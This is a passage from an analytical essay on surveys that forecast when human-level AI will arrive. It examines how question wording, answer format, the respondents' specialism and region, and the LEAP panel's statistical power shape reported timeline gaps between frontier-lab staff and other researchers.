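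This may well explain why respondents give such a late FAOL date after giving a late date for a particular job, but it doesn't explain the late date for the job. The effect of order also can't be separated from that of wording in the existing data, because everyone who answered the FAOL question had first answered the questions about occupations. AI Impacts could separate them by asking some respondents the FAOL question without the occupation questions. Even if the date then moved decades earlier, that wouldn't show which answer was better, because thinking through hard cases might make people too pessimistic or might correct a hasty first guess.

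A third possibility is that respondents to the FAOL question estimated when society would *let* machines do all the work. Both definitions include the same instruction to think about feasibility, but "full automation of labour" sounds more like an economy than "high-level machine intelligence" does. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question asked about feasibility, not deployment. If researchers reviewing the field can misread the definition, some respondents to a fifteen-minute survey probably did too.

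In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi considered a version of this explanation in which respondents expect people to bar AI from at least one job. Protecting a single profession, such as judge or priest, would delay full automation indefinitely. However, the dates for other jobs don't look like forecasts of adoption. Truck driving has obvious safety rules and many workers who would object to losing their jobs, yet respondents in 2016 gave its automation a 50% chance within eleven years. If they had been thinking about adoption throughout the block of questions, they would presumably have allowed more time for laws and habits to change. They could still have started thinking about adoption when they reached the final question.

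Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without disruption. This could also widen the gap between the dates, since people answering the FAOL question could allow for disasters. But to explain the gap, they would have to consider such disasters very likely. Suppose respondents would give FAOL an 80% chance by 2098 if nothing went badly wrong. To lower that to 50%, they would have to put the chance of a disaster preventing it for the rest of the century at about 38%. Some AI researchers may think so, but this seems unlikely to have been the typical view in 2016, when the gap was already 75 years.

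Grace and colleagues also produced a third estimate, which is closer to the HLMI date. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it, and projected the same rate forward. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This supports the HLMI date only weakly, because the projection does not account for acceleration and concerns human-level performance in one area, such as image recognition, which falls far short of automating every job.

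The evidence best fits the explanation that people picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation", and that the earlier questions about particular jobs strengthen the contrast. Misreadings about adoption probably also contribute to the difference in dates. A better test would ask the same people both questions, then ask those who gave different dates why.

Until someone settles this, the question of when researchers expect human-level AI has several defensible answers. Adamczewski combined the 2023 HLMI and FAOL forecasts into a single forecast with a 50% year of 2073, 26 years later than the HLMI date that news stories usually quote. Combining them treats the two questions as equally good measures of one belief. That is reasonable if the answers differ only because of framing, but if respondents were forecasting two different events, the combined date doesn't forecast either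 event.

### Asking for a probability or asking for a year

AI Impacts runs another experiment that changes only the form of the answer. In the fixed-years form, respondents say how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities form, they say how many years it will be until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Each respondent gets the same form throughout the survey to avoid confusion.

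Respondents give points on the same probability curve in both forms. If a respondent in 2023 thought there was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2043, she should write "20 years" next to 50% in one form and "50%" next to 20 years in the other. For a large group, the form shouldn't affect the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance, except through small errors in fitting the curves.

The form of the question has a large effect, always in the same direction. People asked to give probabilities for set years make later forecasts than people asked to give years for set probabilities. Grace and colleagues found an effect of question form on all their prediction questions in 2016, and in pilot studies. Their regression for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which adjusts for gender, citations, seniority and region, implies that the fixed-probabilities form shortened the expected wait by about 29%. That estimate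 on its own is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

Later surveys make chance a much less likely explanation. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the fixed-probabilities form, which asks respondents for years, produced timelines 57% shorter than the fixed-years form, which asks for probabilities. In a model that also included respondents' personal characteristics, the form of the question was the only significant predictor of when someone expected HLMI. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a difference in the same direction for that year's survey. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the forecast chance of HLMI reached 50% in 2040 (17 years away) among respondents who supplied years and in 2057 (34 years away) among those who supplied probabilities.

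These percentages don't show that the effect has grown since 2016, because the 2016 and 2019 figures come from regressions on individual answers, while the 2023 figure compares two combined forecasts. Zhang and colleagues also used an easier definition of HLMI. The effect is still large. The combined forecasts from the two halves of the 2023 sample were 17 years apart, which is more than the 13 years by which the overall combined date moved between 2022 and 2023.

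It isn't clear why the effect occurs, but one plausible reason is that the fixed-probabilities form gives respondents little room to express doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. A sceptic who has to name a year for a 90% chance must treat HLMI as very likely to arrive eventually, and may pick a distant but not extremely distant year. In the fixed-years form, the same sceptic can give 30% for 50 years as a last answer. The fitted curve must then reach 50% at some later date, possibly much later.

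It is also unclear which form gives more accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues knew of earlier studies that had found similar differences, but of no clear guidance on this, so their published date for HLMI averages the two forms. In 2023 that date was 2047, which neither half of the sample gave as its own 50% year.

### How wording can create or hide a gap

The executives' forecast of about 2027 is fifteen years earlier than the researchers' forecast of 2042. Forecasts from the same population of researchers differ by 56 years depending on whether the question asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL). That difference is nearly four times as large as the one between executives and researchers, and larger than most claimed gaps between lab staff and other researchers.

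If a pollster had asked lab staff about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in December 2024, and they had given it a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, their date would be seven years earlier than the other researchers' HLMI date of 2042. A journalist who compared the poll with the date for full automation of labor (FAOL), 2098, would report a gap of 63 years. Both dates would be accurate, but 56 of those 63 years would come from the difference between the two questions.

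The form of the answer also matters because reporters and pollsters often just ask for a year, which resembles the fixed-probabilities form that produces earlier dates. If lab staff had answered "2035" to such a question in 2023, their answer would have been twelve years earlier than the combined forecast of 2047, but only five years earlier than the 2040 forecast from researchers who answered in the fixed-probabilities form. Seven of those twelve years would have come from comparing one form with an average of two.

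A similar correction would shrink the gap between executives and researchers. In 2023, the wait implied by researchers who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years was about 70% as long as the wait in the combined estimate. If that was also true in December 2024, researchers asked for a year would have said about 2037 instead of 2042, and the gap would fall from fifteen years to about ten. This estimate is rough because the proportion may have changed and the executives did not say that their dates marked a 50% chance of AGI.

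Question wording can also hide or even reverse a real difference between the groups. Suppose lab staff expect a 30% shorter wait for HLMI than other researchers do, whichever form of the question they answer. In 2023, lab staff who supplied probabilities for set years would then have given HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2047, while other researchers who supplied years for set probabilities would have said 2040. Lab staff would have looked seven years more sceptical even though they expected HLMI sooner.

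Headline years from two groups can be compared only if both groups answered the same question in the same form. The same problem applies to forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which write their own definitions of AGI. An analyst can't correct a mismatched comparison by subtracting 56 or 17 years, because those figures come from published researchers as a whole, and lab staff may be more or less sensitive to wording.

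When two groups have answered the same question, though, wording can't explain the difference between them. If lab staff say 2035 and academics say 2042 after reading an identical definition of HLMI, the seven-year gap must come from differences between the groups or in who chose to answer. The two groups might still understand the words differently. An engineer who builds coding assistants may think of a "task" as something done at a computer, while a university roboticist thinks of plumbing. A survey could check for this by randomly assigning people in both groups to either the HLMI question, which asks about tasks, or the FAOL question, which asks about occupations. If lab staff gave earlier dates on both questions, a different reading of "task" would be unlikely to explain the gap.

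## Differences by specialism, community and place

In the 2000s a small group of researchers began to call their goal "artificial general intelligence", to set themselves apart from colleagues working on narrower problems such as translation or image recognition. These AGI researchers are the closest historical equivalent of today's lab staff, because they also chose to work on general AI when most of the field did not. Three studies compared their timelines with those of other AI researchers, and in all three the AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner.

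### People who set out to build general AI

The oldest data come from a collection of public predictions compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted the people who made them into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. It reduced each statement to one year, roughly the first in which the person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. For example, someone who wrote in 2005 that thinking machines would probably exist within 25 years would count as predicting 2030.

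Among predictions made since 2000, the median year was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else.

The analysts ranked each group's predictions from earliest to latest and compared people at the same position in each ranking. AGI researchers expected human-level AI about five years sooner than other AI researchers at the early end, 18 years sooner at the median and at least sixty years sooner at the late end. Both groups therefore included people who expected human-level AI soon. They differed mainly in their sceptics, who gave much later dates if they worked in other areas of AI.

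These figures are rough. The predictions span at least twelve years, so part of the gap could come from one group having made more of its predictions early in that period. Each author also had their own idea of human-level AI, and converting their statements to a common format can't remove those differences. The collection includes only people who published a prediction, and researchers who think the question is silly rarely do.

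AI Impacts suggests that such a gap means either one group has better information or at least one group is biased, and it describes how bias could arise even if everyone reasons well. Suppose a thousand graduates make honest but noisy guesses about when AGI will arrive, and their guesses average 40 years from now. The hundred with the earliest guesses go into AGI research, and the rest decide it isn't worth a career. The AGI researchers will then have much shorter timelines than the others, although they know nothing extra. The same could happen at a frontier lab if people who expect AGI soon are keener to work there.

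A survey gives a fairer comparison than collected statements because everyone answers the same question. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) gave four groups the same questionnaire between November 2012 and May 2013. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They also estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level. The table gives the median answers.

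| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Chance of far surpassing humans within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |

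The AGI group's 50% year was ten years earlier than the most-cited authors'. Only 29 of those authors replied, and people tend to answer in round decades, so a few different answers could have changed the gap a lot. The two groups' means are also almost identical (2073 and 2072), but respondents could pick any year up to 5000, so a few extremely late answers can distort a mean.

The two groups disagreed more clearly about what would happen next. AGI researchers gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors. On average, they put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 24%, compared with 8%. This resembles the divide Field and colleagues found between academics and lab researchers.

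The AGI researchers also strongly influenced the survey's best-known result, a combined 50% year of 2040. They made up 20% of invitees but 42% of respondents, and each of the other three groups had a median of 2048 or later. Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised the AGI conferences, so these respondents knew who was running the survey. By contrast, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. To find out what other non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to answer, but only three did.

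AI Impacts' summary, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, lists 2040 as the 50% year for the most-cited authors, which would mean there was no gap between them and the AGI group. The original paper gives 2050. All three dates that the summary lists for the most-cited authors match the combined results, so someone probably copied the wrong row.

The strongest early comparison is a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They approached people at random at two mainstream conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and at a joint event on human-level AI (HLAI) that included the annual AGI conference. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 119 came from the mainstream conferences and 45 from HLAI.

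Respondents estimated how many years it would take for AI to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. The questions did not use the term AGI. For the 90% and 99% levels, respondents gave separate forecasts for a collection of specialised systems and for one broadly capable system. Across the whole sample, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that a single system could do 90% of tasks within 32.5 years.

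Gruetzemacher and colleagues then estimated the effect of attending HLAI using a regression on the logarithm of each forecast, adjusting for job role, gender and region of residence. HLAI attendees expected a wait about 50% shorter than otherwise similar people from the mainstream conferences for a single system able to do 90% of tasks, and about 54% shorter for one able to do 99%. The difference was smaller (about 31%) and only weakly significant for specialised systems able to do half of all tasks.

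Overconfident respondents don't explain the result. In separate questions about AI milestones over the next few years, 41 of the 157 experts gave at least one answer of 0% or 100%. The HLAI effect hardly changed when the researchers added this to the regression as a warning sign of poor forecasting. Fewer years separated HLAI attendees' 10% and 90% dates, which the researchers reported as lower uncertainty. But halving the time until each date also halves the gap between the dates, so HLAI attendees may have been no more certain relative to the length of their timelines.

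Forecasts seem to differ far less by mainstream conference or technical field than by interest in building general AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues compared researchers who had published at the two original venues with those from the four added venues, and the 50% dates for HLMI differed by only three months. The change of venues can't explain why the researchers' date fell by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Toby Walsh's 2017 survey of AI and robotics researchers found the two specialisms only four years apart, at 2061 and 2065.

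This history is useful, but it doesn't give an estimate for lab staff. Müller and Bostrom described the people pursuing general AI in 2012 as a small minority. The frontier labs have since turned that goal into an industry, and many of their employees may have joined for the pay, the computing power or the engineering problems. Belief in AGI was probably a weaker reason for joining a lab than for paying to attend an AGI conference in 2012, which would make the gap between lab staff and other researchers smaller than the earlier one. But lab staff can also see unreleased models, which the earlier AGI researchers could not, and this could make the gap larger.

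Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for each person's employer and job title, which could have provided more direct evidence, but they grouped people by role and did not separate out the labs. For forecasts about 90% or more of human tasks, they found no statistically significant difference between founders and students, academics, researchers, engineers or executives. With only 157 people across six roles, they could easily have missed a real difference.

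### Where people studied and where they live

Place first emerged as a strong predictor of timelines in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The gap was even wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

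The same respondents also forecast when machines could do particular jobs. The table shows how many years after 2016 each group expected there to be a 50% chance that machines could do each job.

| Milestone | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 124 |
| HLMI | 30 | 74 |
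| FAOL | 104 | 169 |

The Asian-educated group gave earlier forecasts on every row, but the size of the gap varied widely. It expected HLMI in less than half the time, and an automated truck driver in almost the same time. General optimism about technology would presumably have produced a more even pattern. Europeans gave the earliest forecast for automating the job of AI researcher, at 80 years.

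Later surveys also found this difference for HLMI, though it was smaller or less certain. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that people who had studied in Asia had timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. That estimate came from a model with only demographic information, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when they added features of the survey, such as the form of the question. Where people studied shouldn't affect which form they received, so the sample of 296 may have been too small to measure the regional effect precisely.

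The larger AI Impacts surveys are more convincing. Grace and colleagues report that in both 2022 and 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. In 2023, the Asian-educated group expected it 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined.

The 44-year gap in 2016 and the later 11-year gap aren't directly comparable, because the first is between Asia and North America alone, while the second adds Europe and other regions to the comparison group. European-educated respondents fell between the other two groups in 2016, so including them would have narrowed the gap that year too. The combined forecast for HLMI also fell from 45 years away to 24, which left less room for large differences in years.

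The cause of this difference is unclear. It could reflect what students hear about AI at university, how people from different countries interpret the question, or who goes on to publish at these conferences. It is weak evidence about the effect of where someone lives now, because all these surveys recorded where people took their first degree, and many of the Asian-educated respondents had since moved away. For example, a researcher who studied in Beijing and works in San Francisco counts as Asian.

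Gruetzemacher and colleagues recorded the continent where respondents lived, and their estimates show the opposite pattern. After adjusting for conference, role and gender, respondents in North America expected waits about 34% to 46% shorter than those in Asia, depending on the milestone. These percentages come from subtracting one regional estimate from another. The researchers didn't test the difference directly, and the sample was small, so it may well be due to chance.

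The two results are compatible. If Asian-educated researchers with short timelines were especially likely to move to the United States, Asian-educated researchers could have shorter timelines as a group even though people living in the United States had shorter timelines than people living in Asia. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility is a reason not to use place of study as a proxy for place of residence.

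Timelines can differ greatly by place, but being American is not associated with expecting AGI early. In the 2016 survey, American-educated researchers gave one of the latest dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though OpenAI was already operating in San Francisco. If researchers in San Francisco did have unusually short timelines, there were too few of them to make the American average early.

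### The missing Bay Area question

None of these surveys recorded whether respondents lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and apparently no other survey of AI timelines has either. The third comparison, between Bay Area residents and people with similar jobs elsewhere, is therefore untested.

Impressions are a poor substitute for a survey because people are bad at judging the views around them. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents' HLMI dates varied enormously, yet more than half of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher. Someone who moves to San Francisco and meets many people with short timelines may be noticing a real regional difference, or may have joined an unusual circle of friends.

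AI Impacts could probably test the comparison without a new survey. For its 2023 check on non-response, it looked up the region and type of employer of 369 respondents, and it could use the same method to find the cities where people worked. If one in ten of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question were in the Bay Area, that would give about 170 forecasts, enough to estimate roughly when this group expects HLMI. Outsiders would struggle to do this because the published data are anonymous.

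An analysis of forecasts by location would have to separate the effect of the employer from that of the city. It would help to compare Bay Area lab staff with people at Berkeley and Stanford who don't work for a lab, and with lab staff in London. If the Berkeley academics expected AGI as early as the Bay Area lab staff, that would suggest that ideas spread locally. If the London lab staff expected it equally early and the Berkeley academics did not, the employer would be the better explanation.

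### The AI safety community as a substitute

Surveys of the AI safety community are an imperfect guide to Bay Area opinion, though people sometimes use them as one. The community also has large groups in Oxford, London and Washington, and most people in the Bay Area have nothing to do with it. But many of the organisations that study catastrophic risks from AI are in Berkeley or San Francisco, and their staff often know people at the labs socially.

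Surveys of AI safety researchers have often asked about the danger of AI without asking when AGI will arrive. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports which catastrophic scenarios 75 safety and governance researchers thought most likely when surveyed in August 2020. The organisers found these researchers mainly through leading research organisations. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* has a closer link to the Bay Area, since its author contacted MIRI's research team in Berkeley and people who had recently left OpenAI, but its main questions were also about the size of the risk. A high estimate of risk doesn't imply a short timeline, because someone can think AGI very dangerous and still not expect it until 2070.

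A survey from February 2026 does give dates. It questioned people attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the study of existential risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports a movement concerned with doing the most good, runs the summit. Before the meeting, the organisers asked attendees when there would be a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. They told attendees to consider feasibility, not adoption.

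Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median year given for a 50% chance was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full set from 2027 to 2045. Some commented that the need to automate physical jobs had made their dates later, by one to three years in one case.

The safety leaders' median is nine years earlier than the 2042 that published researchers gave for HLMI in December 2024, but much of that gap could come from differences between the surveys. The safety leaders answered 14 months later, were asked about a threshold of only 90% of jobs, and named a year instead of giving probabilities. The wording experiments roughly suggest that published researchers would have said about 2037 if asked to name a year, which alone would reduce the gap to four years.

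The wording about jobs complicates this comparison. When published researchers answered a question about *all* occupations, their 50% year was 2098. If asking about jobs still pushes forecasts much later when the threshold is 90%, the safety leaders are decades earlier than published researchers would have been on the same question. The size of the difference therefore depends on which of the two AI Impacts questions is closer to the summit's question, which nobody has put to published researchers.

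Critics of the survey made the more basic objection that its sample selects for people with short timelines. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career preparing for it, and is unlikely to become a leader in the field. People who worry about the harms of today's AI tend to call themselves AI ethicists and mix with different people. One critic also argued that the organisers chose guests partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, gave them essays by central figures in the same circle to read, and then reported their agreement as the view of the field's leaders.

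The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk attracts people with a particular outlook. They disputed that the reading material had influenced the answers, because they thought many people had probably responded before reading the essays or seeing the full programme. This reply deals mostly with the survey's questions about how to allocate money and staff. It doesn't answer the objection about timelines, since people can arrive with short timelines without having read the essays.

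Selection does not show that a forecast is wrong, and people who have thought about AGI for years may forecast it more accurately than a conference author who spends two minutes on the question. Over the twelve years after Müller and Bostrom's survey, published researchers moved to a date close to the 2040 that AGI conference attendees had given, even though AI Impacts asked them about a harder milestone. This slightly supports the early forecasters, although nobody can say which group was right until AGI arrives or fails to. Even an accurate forecast can come from an unrepresentative group. The summit survey is reasonable evidence of what its guests believe, but people outside AI, chip designers and most machine-learning engineers in San Francisco had no chance of an invitation.

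An informal poll of 10 to 12 METR employees, reported on the online forum LessWrong, has the same limitation on a smaller scale. METR is a Berkeley non-profit that measures the length of tasks frontier models can complete, so its staff live near the labs and work closely with their models. They also chose a job that matters most if AI is advancing quickly. Researchers in Berkeley's computer science department, who work nearby, might have answered quite differently. With so few respondents, one or two different answers could also noticeably move the median.

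## Panels that put the same questions to lab staff and others

LEAP sends identical questions to AI company employees, computer scientists, economists and policy researchers in the same few weeks, so wording and survey date can't explain a gap between these groups. Such a gap could reflect real disagreement, chance or differences in who agreed to take part. The summit guests and METR employees had no matching group of outsiders who answered the same question.

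In the panel's first results, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found no systematic differences between the four groups of experts. They wrote that this raised questions about the popular belief that AI company employees are more optimistic about fast progress. But the panel included few lab staff, and the tests could easily have missed a large difference between them and everyone else.

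### Who is on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute sends LEAP's panellists five or six forecasting questions about once a month, and plans to continue for at least three years. A total of 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. The institute put the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

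The computer scientists are a more select group than the respondents to the AI Impacts surveys. Murphy and colleagues looked mainly for highly cited authors and for people whose papers had received top reviewer ratings at two leading conferences.

The survey team drew up two lists of people in industry. One had 209 contributors to recent models from about 20 leading labs, and the other had 370 technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. The second list included staff at firms such as Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, and the defence company Anduril, neither of which trains frontier language models. Most of the people on the original industry lists therefore did not work at a frontier lab.

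New panellists reported their current employer, and the researchers reclassified anyone who had moved. For example, a computer scientist identified through her university papers who now works at Anthropic counts as industry. This avoids the out-of-date affiliations that affect the AI Impacts surveys.

After this reclassification, 20 of the 76 industry respondents (26%) worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 worked for other leading model developers or well-funded AI companies, or had contributed to leading models. The other 35 had joined the panel in other ways, such as through recommendations from people already invited.

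Industry employees were the hardest group to recruit. Of the 1,640 people on the expanded industry list, 57 (3.5%) took part, compared with between 8 and 9% of computer scientists and economists and 11% of policy experts. LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey, which may be too little to attract highly paid engineers, and some lab employees may worry about revealing confidential information. Murphy and colleagues mention that several panellists decline particular questions because they have inside information. If those panellists work at labs, their answers are missing from the questions where their knowledge might lead them to answer differently from other panellists.

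LEAP gives participants a better reason than most surveys to think carefully and answer honestly. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the institute awards prizes for accuracy. It scores yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If an engineer believes an event has a 70% chance, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%. She does best by reporting her real belief, even if her employer's public position is more optimistic. This incentive is weaker for questions about 2040 because the result is many years away.

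### What the weighting can correct

Employees of top labs made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues defined these labs as the ten companies behind the 20 models trained with the most computing power. People with links to effective altruism, many of whom worry about advanced AI, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents.

The researchers corrected for these differences by raking, a standard polling method that adjusts how much each person's answer counts until the sample matches the invitation list on several traits. Raking increased the top labs' share of the weighted sample from 8% to 16% and cut the effective altruists' share to 12%.

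The weighting barely changed the panel's forecasts, but this is weak evidence that lab staff think much like everyone else. As in the AI Impacts surveys, they are too small a group to have much effect on the combined forecast. Even if every lab employee gave a higher forecast than the median expert, doubling their share from 8% to 16% would move the median by only about 0.13 standard deviations. The two main corrections may also have cancelled out. If effective altruists and lab staff both expect fast progress, giving effective altruists less weight lowers the forecasts, while giving lab staff more weight raises them.

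Weighting also can't correct for lab employees who never joined the panel if their opinions differ from those of the colleagues who did. If the most optimistic engineers were too busy to take part, counting their less optimistic colleagues twice would not recover their views. The tests for differences between the expert groups also used unweighted answers, so staff of the five leading companies remained about a quarter of the industry group.

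### The subgroup comparison

Murphy and colleagues compared four expert groups, pair by pair, on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. The six pairs gave 408 comparisons, of which 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. If the groups held identical views, chance alone would produce about 20 significant results. The researchers considered 32 close to what chance would produce.

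The extra 12 results are hard to interpret because the comparisons overlap. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, most of which asked for several dates or percentiles, and many respondents answered more than one question. A few unusually optimistic economists could therefore produce a cluster of significant results.

The total is even less informative about industry, because only three of the six pairs, or 204 of the 408 comparisons, include the industry group. Depending on how many of the 32 significant results came from those pairs, the share of industry's comparisons that showed a significant difference could be anywhere from zero to 16%, which is about three times the rate expected from chance.

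Counting significant results also ignores the direction of the differences. Industry employees might have expected slightly faster progress than computer scientists on all 68 forecasts, but if no single difference was large enough to be significant, this pattern would have added nothing to the count.

The analysts could make better use of the same data by giving each respondent a single score for how fast they expect progress to be across all the questions. Averaging many answers would remove some of the noise in individual forecasts, and the analysts could then compare the scores of lab staff with everyone else's. This would require one test instead of hundreds, though it would still compare a small number of people.

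### How large a gap the tests could miss

The researchers measured the size of each difference with Cliff's delta, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other. It equals the share of pairs in which the member of the first group gives the higher forecast, minus the share in which the member of the second group does. Suppose three engineers forecast 20%, 30% and 50%, while three economists forecast 10%, 25% and 40%. The engineer's forecast is higher in six of the nine pairs and lower in three, so delta is (6 − 3)/9, or about 0.33. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to give higher forecasts, and a delta of 1 means every engineer gives a higher forecast than every economist.

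The size of delta that a test is likely to detect depends on the sizes of the two groups. If groups of sizes *m* and *n* have the same distribution of views, delta varies around zero with a standard error of about √((*m* + *n* + 1) / (3*mn*)). An observed delta is significant at the 5% level when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a study to have an 80% chance of getting such a result, which is the usual target, the true delta must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero.

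With 76 people in each group, the standard error is 0.094, so the test needs a true delta of about 0.26. For the 20 employees of the five leading companies against the other 319 experts, the standard error is 0.133 and the required delta is about 0.37.

In the same study, the median expert predicted that self-driving vehicles would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States in 2030, compared with 12% for the median member of the public and 8% for the median superforecaster. Delta was 0.26 between experts and the public, and 0.37 between experts and superforecasters. A test could reliably detect a difference between the 20 lab employees and the other experts only if it were at least about as large as the difference between experts and superforecasters on this question.

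Across all 68 forecasts, delta between experts and the public averaged only 0.16. Murphy and colleagues easily detected this difference because they had more than a thousand members of the public. A test comparing two groups of 76 people would miss a delta of 0.16 about 60% of the time. LEAP would need about 150 lab staff to reliably detect a difference of this size between them and the other 319 experts.

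The groups were smaller than 76 because not everyone answered every survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 57 industry professionals and 63 computer scientists took part in that round. A comparison between them would need a delta of about 0.30.

Mixing lab staff with other industry employees makes any difference between lab staff and researchers even harder to detect. Suppose all 20 employees of the five leading companies gave higher forecasts than every computer scientist, while the other 56 industry employees had the same views as the computer scientists. Delta between industry and computer science would be 20/76, or 0.26. Even then, the test would fail to find a significant difference about one time in five. If the lab staff had a delta of 0.6 against the computer scientists, still a very large difference, delta for industry as a whole would be only 0.16.

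The same calculation can roughly convert delta into a gap in AGI timelines. Suppose the year by which people give AGI a 50% chance of arriving follows a bell curve within each group, with a standard deviation of 15 years. A delta of 0.26 would then correspond to a seven-year gap between the group averages, and 0.37 to a ten-year gap. If lab staff expected AGI five years sooner than other experts, the panel would usually fail to detect the difference.

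Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between subgroups have less statistical power. Their results are still evidence against a very large difference between industry as a whole and the other groups, which would probably have produced many more significant results. They provide much less evidence about frontier lab staff.

Also, most of the questions were about topics other than timelines, such as electricity use, private investment, drug sales, AI companions and scores on a mathematics benchmark. People can agree on these while expecting AGI at very different times. One panellist pointed out that drugs typically take more than ten years to get approved in the United States. An engineer who expects AGI in 2029 could accept this and give the same forecast for drug sales in 2030 as a colleague who expects AGI in 2060.

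### The dispute over the three scenarios

In the first survey, the closest substitute for a question about AGI described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, it can outperform any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. The "moderate" scenario falls between them.

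This question drew two criticisms. The first appeared in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), which objected that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes and AI-written songs as good as a major label's. People who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that matched their view, and the high starting point might have encouraged everyone to expect more progress.

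One of the LEAP report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panellists had complained that the slow scenario already existed. The critic answered that this didn't rule out an anchoring effect, in which the options people see influence their answers. Measuring that effect would require another version of the question with a less demanding slow scenario.

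This objection matters more for the panel's overall forecast than for comparisons within the panel. All four expert groups read the same scenarios, so an anchor would create a gap between them only if it influenced some groups more than others. But an anchor could make the panel's forecasts look closer to those of lab leaders than they are.

The second criticism led the institute to correct the 23% figure that Gizmodo had repeated, which was a predicted share of panellists, not a probability. The critic compared the question to asking what share of volcano experts will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Almost all the experts will agree on whether it has, so someone who puts the probability of an eruption at only 51% might answer 100%.

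The blogger titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025) distinguishes three quantities that can differ: the probability of rapid progress, the probability that the panel will choose "rapid", and the share of panellists who will choose it. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 22%, close to her probability of rapid progress, but the most likely share is 5%. LEAP scores numerical estimates by squared error, so she should answer 22% if she wants the best expected score. Probably few respondents worked this out.

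The institute had corrected its report by 2 December 2025, but the responses stayed the same, so the correction doesn't show what probabilities the experts would have given.

Asking people to predict a vote can also make groups look more alike than they are. An engineer who is certain that rapid progress will occur, but thinks 40% of the panel will still call it moderate, should answer 60%. An economist who is certain it won't occur, but expects 15% of the panel to say it has, should answer 15%. Their probabilities of rapid progress are 100 percentage points apart, but their answers differ by only 45 points because both are predicting the same panel's vote. This is another reason similar answers from lab staff and other experts would be weak evidence that they agree about AI.

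### The panel's first AGI forecast

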